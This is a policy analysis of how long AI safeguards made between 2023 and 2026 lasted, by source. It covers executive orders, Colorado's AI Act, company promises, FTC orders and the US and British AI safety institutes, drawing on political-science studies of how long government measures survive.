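# How long AI safeguards lasted, by who made them, 2023 to 2026

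## What counts as a safeguard, its source and its end

AI safeguards are rules, promises, public bodies and orders meant to reduce harm from artificial intelligence. For example, a hiring program may reject applicants because of their race, or a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) may help someone plan an attack. Most safeguards are recent. In July 2023 several leading technology companies made safety promises at the White House. That October President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI, and in 2024 Colorado and the European Union passed wide-ranging AI laws. By late 2026 presidents, agencies, companies and legislatures had revoked, renamed, narrowed or postponed many of the safeguards they or their predecessors had made.

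Some safeguards may last longer than others because of who made them. Checking this requires a start date and an end date for each safeguard, and people can reasonably disagree about both. Executive Order 14110 lasted 448 days. Colorado's AI Act was law for about two years, but no company had to comply with it in that time, so it isn't obvious which of the two lasted longer.

### Safeguards and their sources

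A safeguard here means a single provision, so a text with several provisions counts as several safeguards. Colorado's act shows why provisions need separate entries. The 2024 version, summarised in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have required companies using AI for important decisions about people to assess the system's impact, take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and offer anyone who lost out an appeal to a human where feasible. The legislature replaced the act in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) lists the duty of care and the impact assessments among the provisions removed. A right to ask for human review stayed. A single entry for the whole act, whether marked "repealed" or "amended", would not show which provisions ended and which stayed.

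Counting by provision can make a single vote in one legislature look like many separate rollbacks, because a long statute produces dozens of entries and a one-sentence promise produces only one.

The source of a safeguard is the actor whose decision created it: an executive (a president, a governor or a government agency), a company, a legislature or a court. Each uses its own legal forms, and the form largely determines who can later undo the safeguard.

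### The legal forms

An executive order is a written directive from a president to the federal government. A president can issue one quickly because it needs no vote in Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*, a briefing for members of Congress, a later president can generally revoke or change any earlier order. Congress can also cancel the legal effect of an order that rests on power it delegated to the president.

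Agency guidance is an agency's published view of what a law means or how the agency intends to enforce it. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* divides it into interpretive rules and general statements of policy. Before an agency makes a binding rule, it normally has to publish a draft and take public comments. Guidance skips that step, according to a Congressional Research Service report on policy statements, so agencies can issue it faster. They can usually withdraw it faster too. But guidance does not legally bind the public, according to the Department of Transportation's *Background on Guidance*.

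A statute is a law that a legislature passes, usually with the signature of a president or governor. Ending one takes another statute or a court ruling that strikes it down. This is often slow, but Colorado's lawmakers introduced their replacement bill on 1 May 2026 and the governor signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

The EU AI Act is a regulation, which resembles a statute for the whole European Union. A regulation binds everyone it covers, in full, in every member state, without national parliaments having to pass their own laws. *Regulation*, an entry in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, traces these features to Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. To change the Act, the EU's institutions have to adopt an amending regulation.

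A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law requires a company to make. A company that drops one mostly risks embarrassment, although US regulators can pursue a firm that misleads consumers about what it is doing. Some commitments state when they will end. The White House's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* says the companies that made promises in July 2023 intended them to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force", a condition with no fixed date. The law firm Jones Day pointed out this condition to its clients in *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023).

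A consent order is a binding settlement between a regulator and a company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, makes many of them. According to the agency's overview of its powers (FTC, 2025), the company agrees to an order without admitting liability and gives up its right to have a court review it. The commission then takes public comments, normally for thirty days, and decides whether to make the order final. Once the order is final, a federal court can impose a civil penalty for each violation.

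An FTC order mainly binds the company, though, not the commission. Under the standard in the FTC's *Rytr Order*, the commission may set aside its own order when it decides that the order is contrary to the public interest. It set aside its order against Rytr, a company with an AI writing tool, after 369 days, from 18 December 2024 to 22 December 2025, according to the dates in Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* (2025).

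A court judgment is a judge's decision in a dispute between particular parties. It may come with an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it. A preliminary injunction holds only while the case continues, whereas a permanent one can last indefinitely. The losing side can usually appeal, and a higher court can reverse the judgment within months. If the higher court upholds it, other judges may apply the same reasoning to companies that weren't part of the case.

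### How a safeguard ends

A president or agency can revoke a safeguard outright, as President Donald Trump did with Executive Order 14110 through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025). A legislature can repeal a law and replace it. Whoever controls a safeguard can also narrow it to cover fewer systems, firms or duties, or postpone the date its duties begin. A government can rename a body and give it a new mandate, as Britain did in 2025 when it turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. Officials can also leave a rule unenforced without changing its text.

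Any of these is a rollback if it leaves the safeguard weaker than before, but many revisions don't. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes American states that cut back their early AI laws and others that expanded theirs. If a voluntary commitment lapses as its makers intended when a regulation arrives, the public has probably gained. A company that rewrites a vague policy in measurable terms may have bound itself more tightly, even if the new document is shorter.

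A single edit can both strengthen and weaken a safeguard. Colorado's replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), normally requires the attorney general to give a company notice and sixty days to fix a violation before suing. One clause removes this grace period on 1 January 2030, which makes the law stricter. The same clause also removes the attorney general's duty to report each year on enforcement, which makes the law harder to check. The sensible way to score such a change is to compare who must do what before and after, for which systems, and whether outsiders can find out if they did it.

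### Three clocks

A safeguard's age depends on which of three reasonable dates the count starts from. Adoption is the day somebody signs, passes or announces the safeguard. The application date is the day its duties become binding. First enforcement is the day an authority first uses it against someone.

EU law separates a rule's adoption from its application. An EU regulation usually enters into force twenty days after publication, but people need not obey it until its date of applicability, as the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) explains in *What do 'enter into force' and 'applicability' mean in the Cover Regulation?* (2018). *Article 113* of the AI Act sets both kinds of date, and the EU amended it in 2026. Lawmakers can postpone a safeguard by changing the date it applies, without changing the duties it imposes.

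American records are easier to misread. The Colorado legislature's page for the 2024 act lists 17 May 2024 as both the day the governor approved it and the day it became "effective", but the main duties were to start on 1 February 2026. Lawmakers later moved that date to 30 June 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. The dates for Executive Order 14110 are clearer, and the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a letter to the Speaker of the House, confirms them.

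| Safeguard | Signed | Duties begin | Ended | Days from signature | Days from application date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 30 October 2023 | On signature, with later deadlines for many tasks | 20 January 2025 | 448 | Up to 448 |
| Colorado's AI Act | 17 May 2024 | 1 February 2026, then 30 June 2026 | 14 May 2026 (governor signs replacement) | 727 | 0 |

The Colorado act lasted 279 days longer than the executive order if both are counted from signature, but its duties never applied, so counting from its application date gives a duration of zero. If lawmakers had kept the original date, those duties would have applied for 102 days before the governor signed the replacement.

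The figure of zero depends on how the law is read. Most of the replacement law takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so on a literal reading the 2024 act would stay in place until then, lasting 959 days on paper, and its duties would have come into force on 30 June 2026. Morrison Foerster, however, concluded that the 2024 act would not take effect. More importantly, only the attorney general could enforce it, and the attorney general had already agreed in a lawsuit to hold off for the time being. Zero is therefore the right figure for what the act did, though some lawyers may read its text differently.

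First enforcement usually comes later still. Because of the sixty-day grace period, Colorado's attorney general could not sue over an ordinary, fixable violation of the new law before about March 2027. First enforcement is also the hardest date to use, because many safeguards are never enforced. Executive orders, for example, consist largely of instructions to the president's own staff, and courts don't fine agencies for missing the deadlines in them.

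### On paper and in practice

A safeguard, whether a text or a body, survives on paper as long as it formally exists. Checking this takes time but little judgement, because it involves finding the safeguard in its official source (a register, a statute book, a company's website) and looking for any later text that withdraws it.

A safeguard survives in practice as long as people still carry out the protective activity it called for. Evidence of this is a dated record of someone doing what the provision requires, such as testing a model or notifying a rejected applicant. A lack of fines is weak evidence that a safeguard has ended, because companies may be complying. A lack of news is also weak evidence, because FTC investigations are generally secret until the commission files a complaint.

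An order and what happens in practice often differ. In January 2009 President Barack Obama ordered the detention camp at Guantánamo Bay to close within a year, but it stayed open throughout his presidency. The Congressional Research Service uses the case to show that an executive order is not always enough to achieve its purpose, even where a president has wide power over the policy. A company may also keep running a safety test after the order behind it has ended, because its engineers find the test useful or its customers ask for the results.

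### Safeguards that are still standing

Many safeguards from these years have not ended, so nobody knows how long they will last. Statisticians call these censored cases. Similarly, if a couple in a survey of marriages married three years ago and are still together, the survey shows only that their marriage has lasted at least three years.

Leaving out safeguards that are still in force would make safeguards look more fragile than they are, since only the failures would remain. Treating the present day as their end would have a similar effect. The accurate entry is "at least this long", which carries little information for young safeguards. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* describes a chatbot safety law that the state legislature passed in May 2026, with duties that begin on 1 January 2027. In early December 2026,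 the law has lasted about half a year, but its duties have not begun. It could hardly have failed yet, so its survival is almost no evidence of whether legislatures make durable safeguards.

### Mixed cases

Several actors often contribute to the same safeguard. We attribute each safeguard to the actor whose decision created that particular obligation, and start a new entry when a different actor creates a new obligation.

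If a company publishes a testing policy and a legislature later requires such policies by law, this report counts the company's policy and the legislature's requirement as separate safeguards. The policy keeps its original start date. If the company then cuts its policy back to the legal minimum, the report counts that as a company rollback, and the legislature's safeguard remains in force. The report also counts the July 2023 promises as the companies' safeguards, although White House officials brokered them.

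A settlement's source is whoever made it binding. When a state attorney general negotiates terms with a company and a judge enters them as a court order, the source is the court, because changing the terms normally requires going back to the judge. If the two sides only sign an agreement, the source is the attorney general, an executive official. An FTC consent order that the commission issues itself also counts as executive. Rytr's case supports this classification, because two commissioners were enough to end the order without a judge's approval.

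The actor who ends a safeguard needs a separate entry, because it is often not the one who made it. In Colorado, the legislature wrote the 2024 act. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to stop it, and the federal government joined the suit. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) records how a magistrate judge responded on 27 April to a joint request that included a temporary halt to enforcement, which the state's attorney general had agreed to. The legislature replaced the act less than three weeks later. The legislature was therefore both the act's source and the actor that formally ended it, but a court, a company, and the federal and state governments were also involved in the weeks before the replacement.

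## What long-run studies say about how long orders, agencies and laws last

Decades before anyone wrote rules for AI, political scientists were studying how long government measures last. Most of their data come from the US federal government and cover executive orders, agencies, spending programs and major laws. The data show roughly how often these measures normally end, and the researchers' explanations for why some last longer than others lead to fairly specific expectations about AI safeguards.

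### How often they end

Presidents leave most executive orders in place. *Executive action that lasts* (Lowande and Poznansky, 2024) examined the nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937 and January 2021. Excluding ceremonial orders, such as those creating service awards, presidents had revoked about 26%.

Other counts range from 12% to 50%, mostly because they include different kinds of change. James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee, in Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017), counted only orders that a later president reversed. They found 508, or 12%, of the 4,244 orders that presidents from Harry Truman to Barack Obama signed. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on what holds presidents back from changing old orders, reports that presidents altered 50% of orders from 1949 to 2013 in some way. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders in more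 than one group.

Revocations on a single day can also distort the count. Much of this work builds on *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017), which used survival analysis (methods for estimating the risk that something ends at each age) on orders from 1937 to 2013. According to Lowande and Poznansky, about 23% of the revocations in Thrower's data come from one order that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986. It revoked more than 360 orders that had survived on paper after they stopped doing anything, and which the White House called "obsolete or inactive".

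Agencies end more often than is commonly thought. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the federal government's manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by the end of 1997. That is 59%, the figure given in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of the study, though Lewis's article mistakenly says 62%. Herbert Kaufman had earlier compared the agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that only 27 of 421 had ended. His sample left out every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973, so it was bound to make agencies look durable.

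Lewis counts an agency as ended only if it disappeared along with all its functions, or if its name, location and function changed together. An agency that only changed its name, or moved whole into a larger department, counts as surviving. Even when an agency ended, its work often continued. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, for example, it created a new board to take over the remaining functions.

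*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) traced spending programs after Congress created them and found that restructuring and termination were both common. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik summarised the study's figures as a 4% to 5% chance of a program changing form or ending in each of its first ten years. That compounds to between 34% and 40% over the ten years.

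Congress leaves some major laws as it passed them and strengthens or weakens others soon afterwards. Maltzman and Shipan (2008) argue in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* that much depends on conditions when a law passes, especially whether the parties shared control of government and how far the House and Senate disagreed. Lowande and Poznansky note that Maltzman and Shipan also expect complex laws to change more, because lawmakers are less sure what such laws will do.

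The yearly rates are surprisingly close. Lewis's 251 endings over 6,550 agency-years come to about 3.8% a year. Lowande and Poznansky put the chance that a president revokes an order during the next full presidential term at 11%, or roughly 3% a year. Thrower has written that executive orders are less durable than laws or regulations. This is probably right for contested orders, but the averages don't show it because they mix controversial orders with routine ones, and the figure for programs includes those that were restructured as well as those that ended. Lowande and Poznansky note that scholars had not explicitly compared the durability of what legislatures and executives create.

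### How many people have to agree

A veto point is a person or body that must consent to a change. Suppose each one has a 1/2 chance of wanting to end a measure and decides independently. A president who can act alone then ends the measure with probability 1/2. If the House, the Senate and the president must all agree, the probability falls to 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/8. In practice their views are not independent, and the extra veto points protect a measure much less when one party holds all three.

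Lewis's results fit this. The risk of an agency ending was about twice as high when the president and Congress shared a party, and agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. Some of the second gap may exist because a president has to use executive action to create an agency that Congress would refuse, so agencies created this way may have more opponents from the start.

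Veto points also do nothing for a measure that everyone in power wants to drop, as with Colorado's AI Act.

### Whether a newcomer inherits it

Opponents who failed to stop an agency's creation tend to try again once they hold power. In Lewis's data, an agency's risk of being ended was about 67% higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office at its creation. This increase is relative, so a yearly risk of 3% would become 5%. A change of majority in the House made no clear difference by itself. But when control of the whole government passed from one party to the other, the risk more than tripled, and agencies were about 20% less likely to reach their tenth year.

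The evidence on executive orders is weaker. Lowande and Poznansky found that a successor from the other party raised the chance of revocation in the next term by about 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 11%. They also reran Thrower's analysis after correcting errors in the data, including 65 orders whose revocations were credited to the wrong president. The corrections changed little, but adding or dropping control variables could turn an effect from positive to negative. The effect of disagreement between the two presidents held up best.

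Most revocations came from a president of the same party as the one who signed the order, and 29% came from the signer himself. Many of these revocations are probably housekeeping, and the older averages may understate how often presidents now reverse a rival's policies. Ballotpedia's *Summary of Trump's first term executive orders on the administrative state* (2024) reports that 21 of the 42 orders Joe Biden signed in his first 100 days aimed directly at revoking Trump administration actions. By contrast, six of the twelve presidents in Pfiffner and Lee's count reversed three orders or fewer in their first 60 days.

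In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) assume that creating an agency is risky, because it may bungle its task or defy the politicians who made it, and that closing one also has a drawback, because the decision is irreversible. Under these assumptions, politicians have reason to see how a new agency performs before they close it. If this is right, surviving the first year or two is weak evidence that an agency is safe from closure.

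### Who would defend it

A policy creates a group of people who would lose from its repeal, and they organise to keep it. Political scientists call this policy feedback. For example, tens of millions of people have benefited from Social Security, the US public pension system, and they object when politicians try to cut it. Companies can do the same. An oil firm that has paid for a lease and built a rig under new rules will fight a return to the old ones.

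Lowande and Poznansky also argue that some orders last because their results are hard for any president to undo. They found that presidents revoked 21% of orders that directly release, move or assign government property or staff, and 30% of orders that mostly set rules or ask for advice. Biden paused construction of the wall on the Mexican border in 2021, but miles of barrier built under Trump are still standing. Most task forces and advisory commissions belong to the second group, because they produce recommendations that a successor can ignore.

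Practice can also outlast a policy that left nothing physical behind. According to a summary on Dominic Ricottone's wiki, David Foster's *Persistent unilateral action* (2025) gives the example of Obama-era memos telling federal prosecutors to stay out of states' legal cannabis markets. The Trump administration repealed the memos, but no enforcement followed.

Laws need defenders, which is a problem for those that are expensive to comply with and don't apply until long after they pass. The companies that will have to comply know who they are on the day the law passes, and they start paying lawyers soon afterwards. Most of the people it will protect don't know who they are, since nobody has yet used the law to appeal a rejected loan or job application. So the law has organised opponents before it has any organised beneficiaries. Legislators can also vote to postpone it while saying they still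 support its aims. After the law starts to apply, companies have less reason to oppose it because they have already spent the money on compliance, and some may prefer to keep a rule their competitors also have to follow.

Counting defenders suggests that a costly statute with delayed requirements is easy to undo until those requirements take effect, whereas it would be hard to undo from the day it passes if veto points were the better guide.

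### Promises without a penalty

A company may sincerely make a promise and later find that it gains more by breaking it. Economists call this time inconsistency. A two-period example with made-up units of value shows how it works.

In the first period, a company promises to test every new product thoroughly before release. If customers and officials fully believe the promise, their trust is worth 8 to the company. In the second period, the tests delay a release. The company loses 2 from the delay if no rival is close and 10 if one is. Each case is equally likely, so the expected loss is 6. A promise the company always keeps is therefore worth 8 − 6 = 2, so the company should want to make it.

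Now suppose the only penalty for breaking the promise is embarrassment, worth 4. If no rival is close, the company runs the tests, because losing 2 is better than losing 4. If a rival is close, it skips them, because losing 4 is better than losing 10. It already gained the trust in the first period, so that trust no longer affects its choice. Outsiders who foresee this will trust the promise less from the start, so suppose their trust is worth only 4. The company's expected loss is 3 (half of 2 plus half of 4), and the promise is worth 4 − 3 = 1.

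A fine of 7 would raise the cost of breaking the promise to 11, more than the cost of the worst delay, so the company would always test and outsiders could believe the promise. The promise would be worth 2 again, and the company would never pay the fine. If there is no penalty and outsiders naively trust the promise fully, it is worth 8 − 3 = 5, and the company does best by making a promise it will break half the time.

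The best-known evidence comes from Responsible Care, an environmental and safety program run by the American chemical industry's trade association. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. A program can therefore stay formally in place for years without making its members behave better than other companies. Other industries may differ, and reputation may influence companies more where customers watch closely. Lowande and Poznansky cite research on international agreements which found that states were more likely to keep formal pledges, partly because breaking one does more damage to their reputation.

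### What these studies can't show about AI

The first problem is that three years is a short period. At a risk of 4% a year, a safeguard has about an 11.5% chance of ending within that time. Out of twenty safeguards, two or three would normally end, and the chance of six or more ending would be only about 2%. The 2% figure assumes that safeguards end independently, but one signature can end dozens of provisions at once.

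AI also changes faster than most of what these studies cover. Reagan's 360 orders had decades to become obsolete. A rule that applies only to models above a fixed amount of training computation could stop covering the most dangerous models in a couple of years, even if nobody amends it. So an AI law may fail while its text stays the same, and frequent amendments may be good maintenance. Fast change also worsens time inconsistency, since keeping a promise can become much harder within months.

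These data are American and mostly federal, so they are a poor guide to how European Union institutions treat their own regulations. None of these studies measured court orders. The expectation for court orders rests only on how they work: the winning party has a reason to defend the order, a judge has to approve changes, and breaking it carries a penalty.

### Predictions for AI safeguards

| Safeguard | Prediction | Evidence against it |
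|---|---|---|
| Executive order | A president from the other party revokes it early, especially the parts that only ask officials for reports or guidance | Most provisions outlast a hostile successor |
| Government AI institute without a statute | It loses its name or mission after a change of government, while much of the work continues | Institutes with and without statutes fare equally well |
| Company promise | The company weakens it when a rival gets close or a release is at stake | Companies keep costly promises under pressure |
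| Statute, counting veto points | It lasts from the day it passes, and changes are small | Legislatures often repeal or gut statutes |
| Statute, counting defenders | Legislators postpone or cut costly duties before they apply, and rarely afterwards | Most costly duties start on time, or fall just as often after they start |
| Court order | It lasts, but binds few parties | Judges or the parties often loosen orders early |

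FTC consent orders belong closer to the executive row, because new commissioners inherit them.

Inheritance and time inconsistency also lead to different predictions about company promises. Companies have no elections, and the executives who made a promise are often still in charge years later. If inheritance matters more, company promises should outlast executive orders and weaken mainly when the leadership changes. If time inconsistency matters more, the same executives should weaken their own promises, and do so close to competitors' releases.

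## Official records of executive orders and government AI institutes

The Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, publishes executive orders and proposed agency rules. It gives reliable start and end dates for the orders. But presidents mostly use orders to direct other officials, and the resulting memos, guides and offices have their own start and end dates. For example, some of what agencies produced under Executive Order 14110 outlasted the order.

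### What Order 14110 required

Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), filled 36 pages in the Federal Register and mostly gave tasks to federal agencies, but its strongest provision applied to companies. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government on their training plans, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on a short list of dangers, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

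The reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that limit, running at full speed, would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations.

The Commerce Department's power to demand these reports came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Although Congress created that power, the reporting duty counts as an executive safeguard because Biden chose to apply the law to AI.

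Most other tasks required agencies to produce a document, and agencies finished many of these on time. The Treasury had 150 days to report on how financial firms should handle AI-related cyber risks, and it published its report in March 2024. NIST had 270 days to write guides to managing the risks of generative AI and to building AI software securely, and it published both on 26 July 2024, the 270th day. Biden's White House announced that agencies had met every 270-day deadline. This was the administration's assessment of its own work, but anyone can check the published documents.

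### What ended and when

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Order 14148, which lists it as item 59 of 78 revocations. House Document 119-28 reprints Order 14148 in full. Many web pages wrongly credit Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. The mistake is understandable because the opening of Order 14179 in the Federal Register (2025) says that it "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". But its later sections describe Order 14110 as already revoked and do not revoke anything themselves.

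Revoking an executive order doesn't automatically cancel what agencies have done under it. In Order 14179, Trump therefore told his advisers to review every action taken under Order 14110. He told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI, so the outcome was decided separately for each action.

**Developers' reports.** Commerce began demanding reports in early 2024, according to the Biden White House. In September 2024 it proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but the rule wasn't final when Biden left office and never took effect. The original demand lost its basis on 20 January 2025. Companies reported confidentially, so outsiders can't tell how useful the reports were.

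**Rules for the government's own AI.** The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memo M-24-10 in March 2024. It gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to adopt minimum precautions for AI that could affect people's rights or safety, or stop using it. Order 14179 gave OMB 60 days to revise the memo, and OMB replaced it with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, ten days late. M-24-10 had been in force for 371 days, including 73 days after the executive order behind it was revoked.

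OMB rolled back its AI safeguards much less than the revocation of the parent order would suggest. Under M-25-21, agencies still have chief AI officers and publish lists of their AI systems, and they still have to test "high-impact" systems, assess their effects and provide human oversight. OMB dropped specific duties to look for and reduce discrimination and to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision. It also gave agencies another year to comply.

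The revocation did not withdraw NIST's guides, which had always been voluntary. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan, which Order 14179 had called for, recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its older AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models had only reached a second draft when Biden left office.

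Biden had also told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report foreigners who trained powerful models on the companies' servers. He based that instruction on the national emergency President Obama declared in 2015 over cyberattacks. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that the emergency remained in effect, so a president who wanted such rules would not have to declare a new emergency.

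The voluntary guides outlasted the compulsory reports, even though Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents more often revoke orders that mostly set rules or ask for advice. Their finding is about orders, and advice can keep circulating after a president revokes the order that asked for it. A guide can also stay published for years without anybody following it.

### Order 14409

Trump signed several AI orders, including one in December 2025 against state AI laws, but for more than a year none of them replaced the reporting duty. In spring 2026 the White House prepared an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It pulled the order on 21 May, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *No Gate, Just Sharing* (2026), a brief for corporate compliance teams. A leaked draft would have asked companies for up to 90 days of early access to their models. On 2 June Trump signed a nearly identical order that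 cut the 90 days to 30.

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets out a process in which a company can ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that specialises in codes and computer networks, consults other officials and decides based on classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. These partners get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure against attack.

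The 30 days therefore come before the limited release to partners, which may come well before a public release. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models.

Officials had 60 days to work out the details. A White House official said they had met the deadline, but the White House would not disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). People briefed at White House meetings said the framework covers only closed models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) the company keeps to itself, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). A model must be "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk to qualify, but the framework clearly defines neither term. During the review, companies would restrict their own employees' access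 to the model and log who used it.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported the same on 13 October. People in the industry told Semafor (*White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, 2026) that firms left out of the briefings may not volunteer for a review they know little about.

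| | Reporting duty in Order 14110 | Testing framework under Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must take part | Yes | No |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and safety tests | Use of the model itself for up to 30 days |
| Dangers | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and others | Cyberattacks, plus undefined national security risks |
| Which models | Those above a published computing threshold | Closed models above a classified threshold |
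| Rules open to the public | Yes | Only the order |

Order 14409 is a new safeguard but, as written, a weaker one. Its one clear advantage is that officials with access to a model can run their own tests, which is usually better than reading a company's account of tests it chose. But American officials already had that kind of access. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that opposed a mandatory federal checkpoint, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had offered models for pre-release testing since 2024. The order brings in the NSA and formalises the process, but leaves out the reporting duty.

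Some critics think the testing is voluntary only in name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order created an unofficial licensing system, because within weeks the administration had restricted two leading models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes much the same argument from the other side of American politics. The Brennan Center (2026) describes one of the restrictions as a federal ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. The other applied to GPT-5.6. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would release the model first only to users the government had vetted.

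However, Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that a mandatory permit would need a basis in a statute, that the order cites none, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose a permit. The legal basis for the Fable restriction also looks doubtful. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, export law was a strained fit, partly because the category that would have covered model weights came from the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule. Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded that rule in May 2025, a year before the administration could have used it.

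Both restrictions came in June, before officials finished the framework in August, so they can't show how the framework works. But they show that the government can penalize companies that refuse its requests, and companies will probably remember this when officials invite them to volunteer. The framework may therefore be stronger in practice than its text suggests, at least while this administration wants it to be. However, this pressure has no written terms or legal limits, and officials could stop applying it without telling anyone.

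### The British institute

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models and study their risks. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on dangers with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

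The UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute seven months after Labour replaced the Conservatives. It also narrowed the institute's mandate and ended its work on bias. The institute therefore fits the prediction that a body without its own statute loses its name or part of its mission when a new government inherits it. But its main protective activity grew. Its technical staff rose from over 30 in May 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and it kept testing models before release, including ones from Anthropic and OpenAI.

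### The American institute

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute two days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and placed it inside NIST. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. That autumn the US and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published reports on the results.

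In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent its outside research partners a new agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness, and asked them to help reduce "ideological bias". In late May the administration still planned to keep "safety" in the name of NIST's AI Safety Institute. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release that gave the renamed body largely the same responsibilities. Within a week the institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

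Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said at an event on 27 May that people would want somewhere to ask whether a model was safe, and "we're not going to regulate it". CAISI's published tasks were consistent with that statement. According to a summary by SSTI, an organisation that follows technology policy, CAISI would write security guidelines and sign voluntary agreements with developers. It would also evaluate models with defence and intelligence agencies. It would represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

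CAISI's testing work grew for about a year. It renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI reported carrying out more than 40 evaluations. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

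In June 2026 the White House issued a directive limiting CAISI's work, according to Gizmodo, which cited the Wall Street Journal. By August, members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular models performed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that the administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

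By late October the centre had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The name changed mainly because the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*.

| | AI Safety Institute, 2024 | CAISI, to May 2026 | CAISSI, late 2026 |
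|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | About $10 million | About $10 million | $10 million, about an eighth of Britain's |
| Developers with testing agreements | 2 | 5 | No announced withdrawals |
| New public reports on particular models | Yes | Yes | Stopped by August 2026 |
| Permanent director | Yes | Briefly, in April 2026 | No |

### Loss of mission or survival

The American renaming can be read as a way of closing the institute without saying so. The administration removed "safety" from the name, took fairness off the agenda, dropped any suggestion of regulation, and told the institute to help American companies resist foreign rules. On this reading, the renaming marked a change of purpose that led to the decline in 2026.

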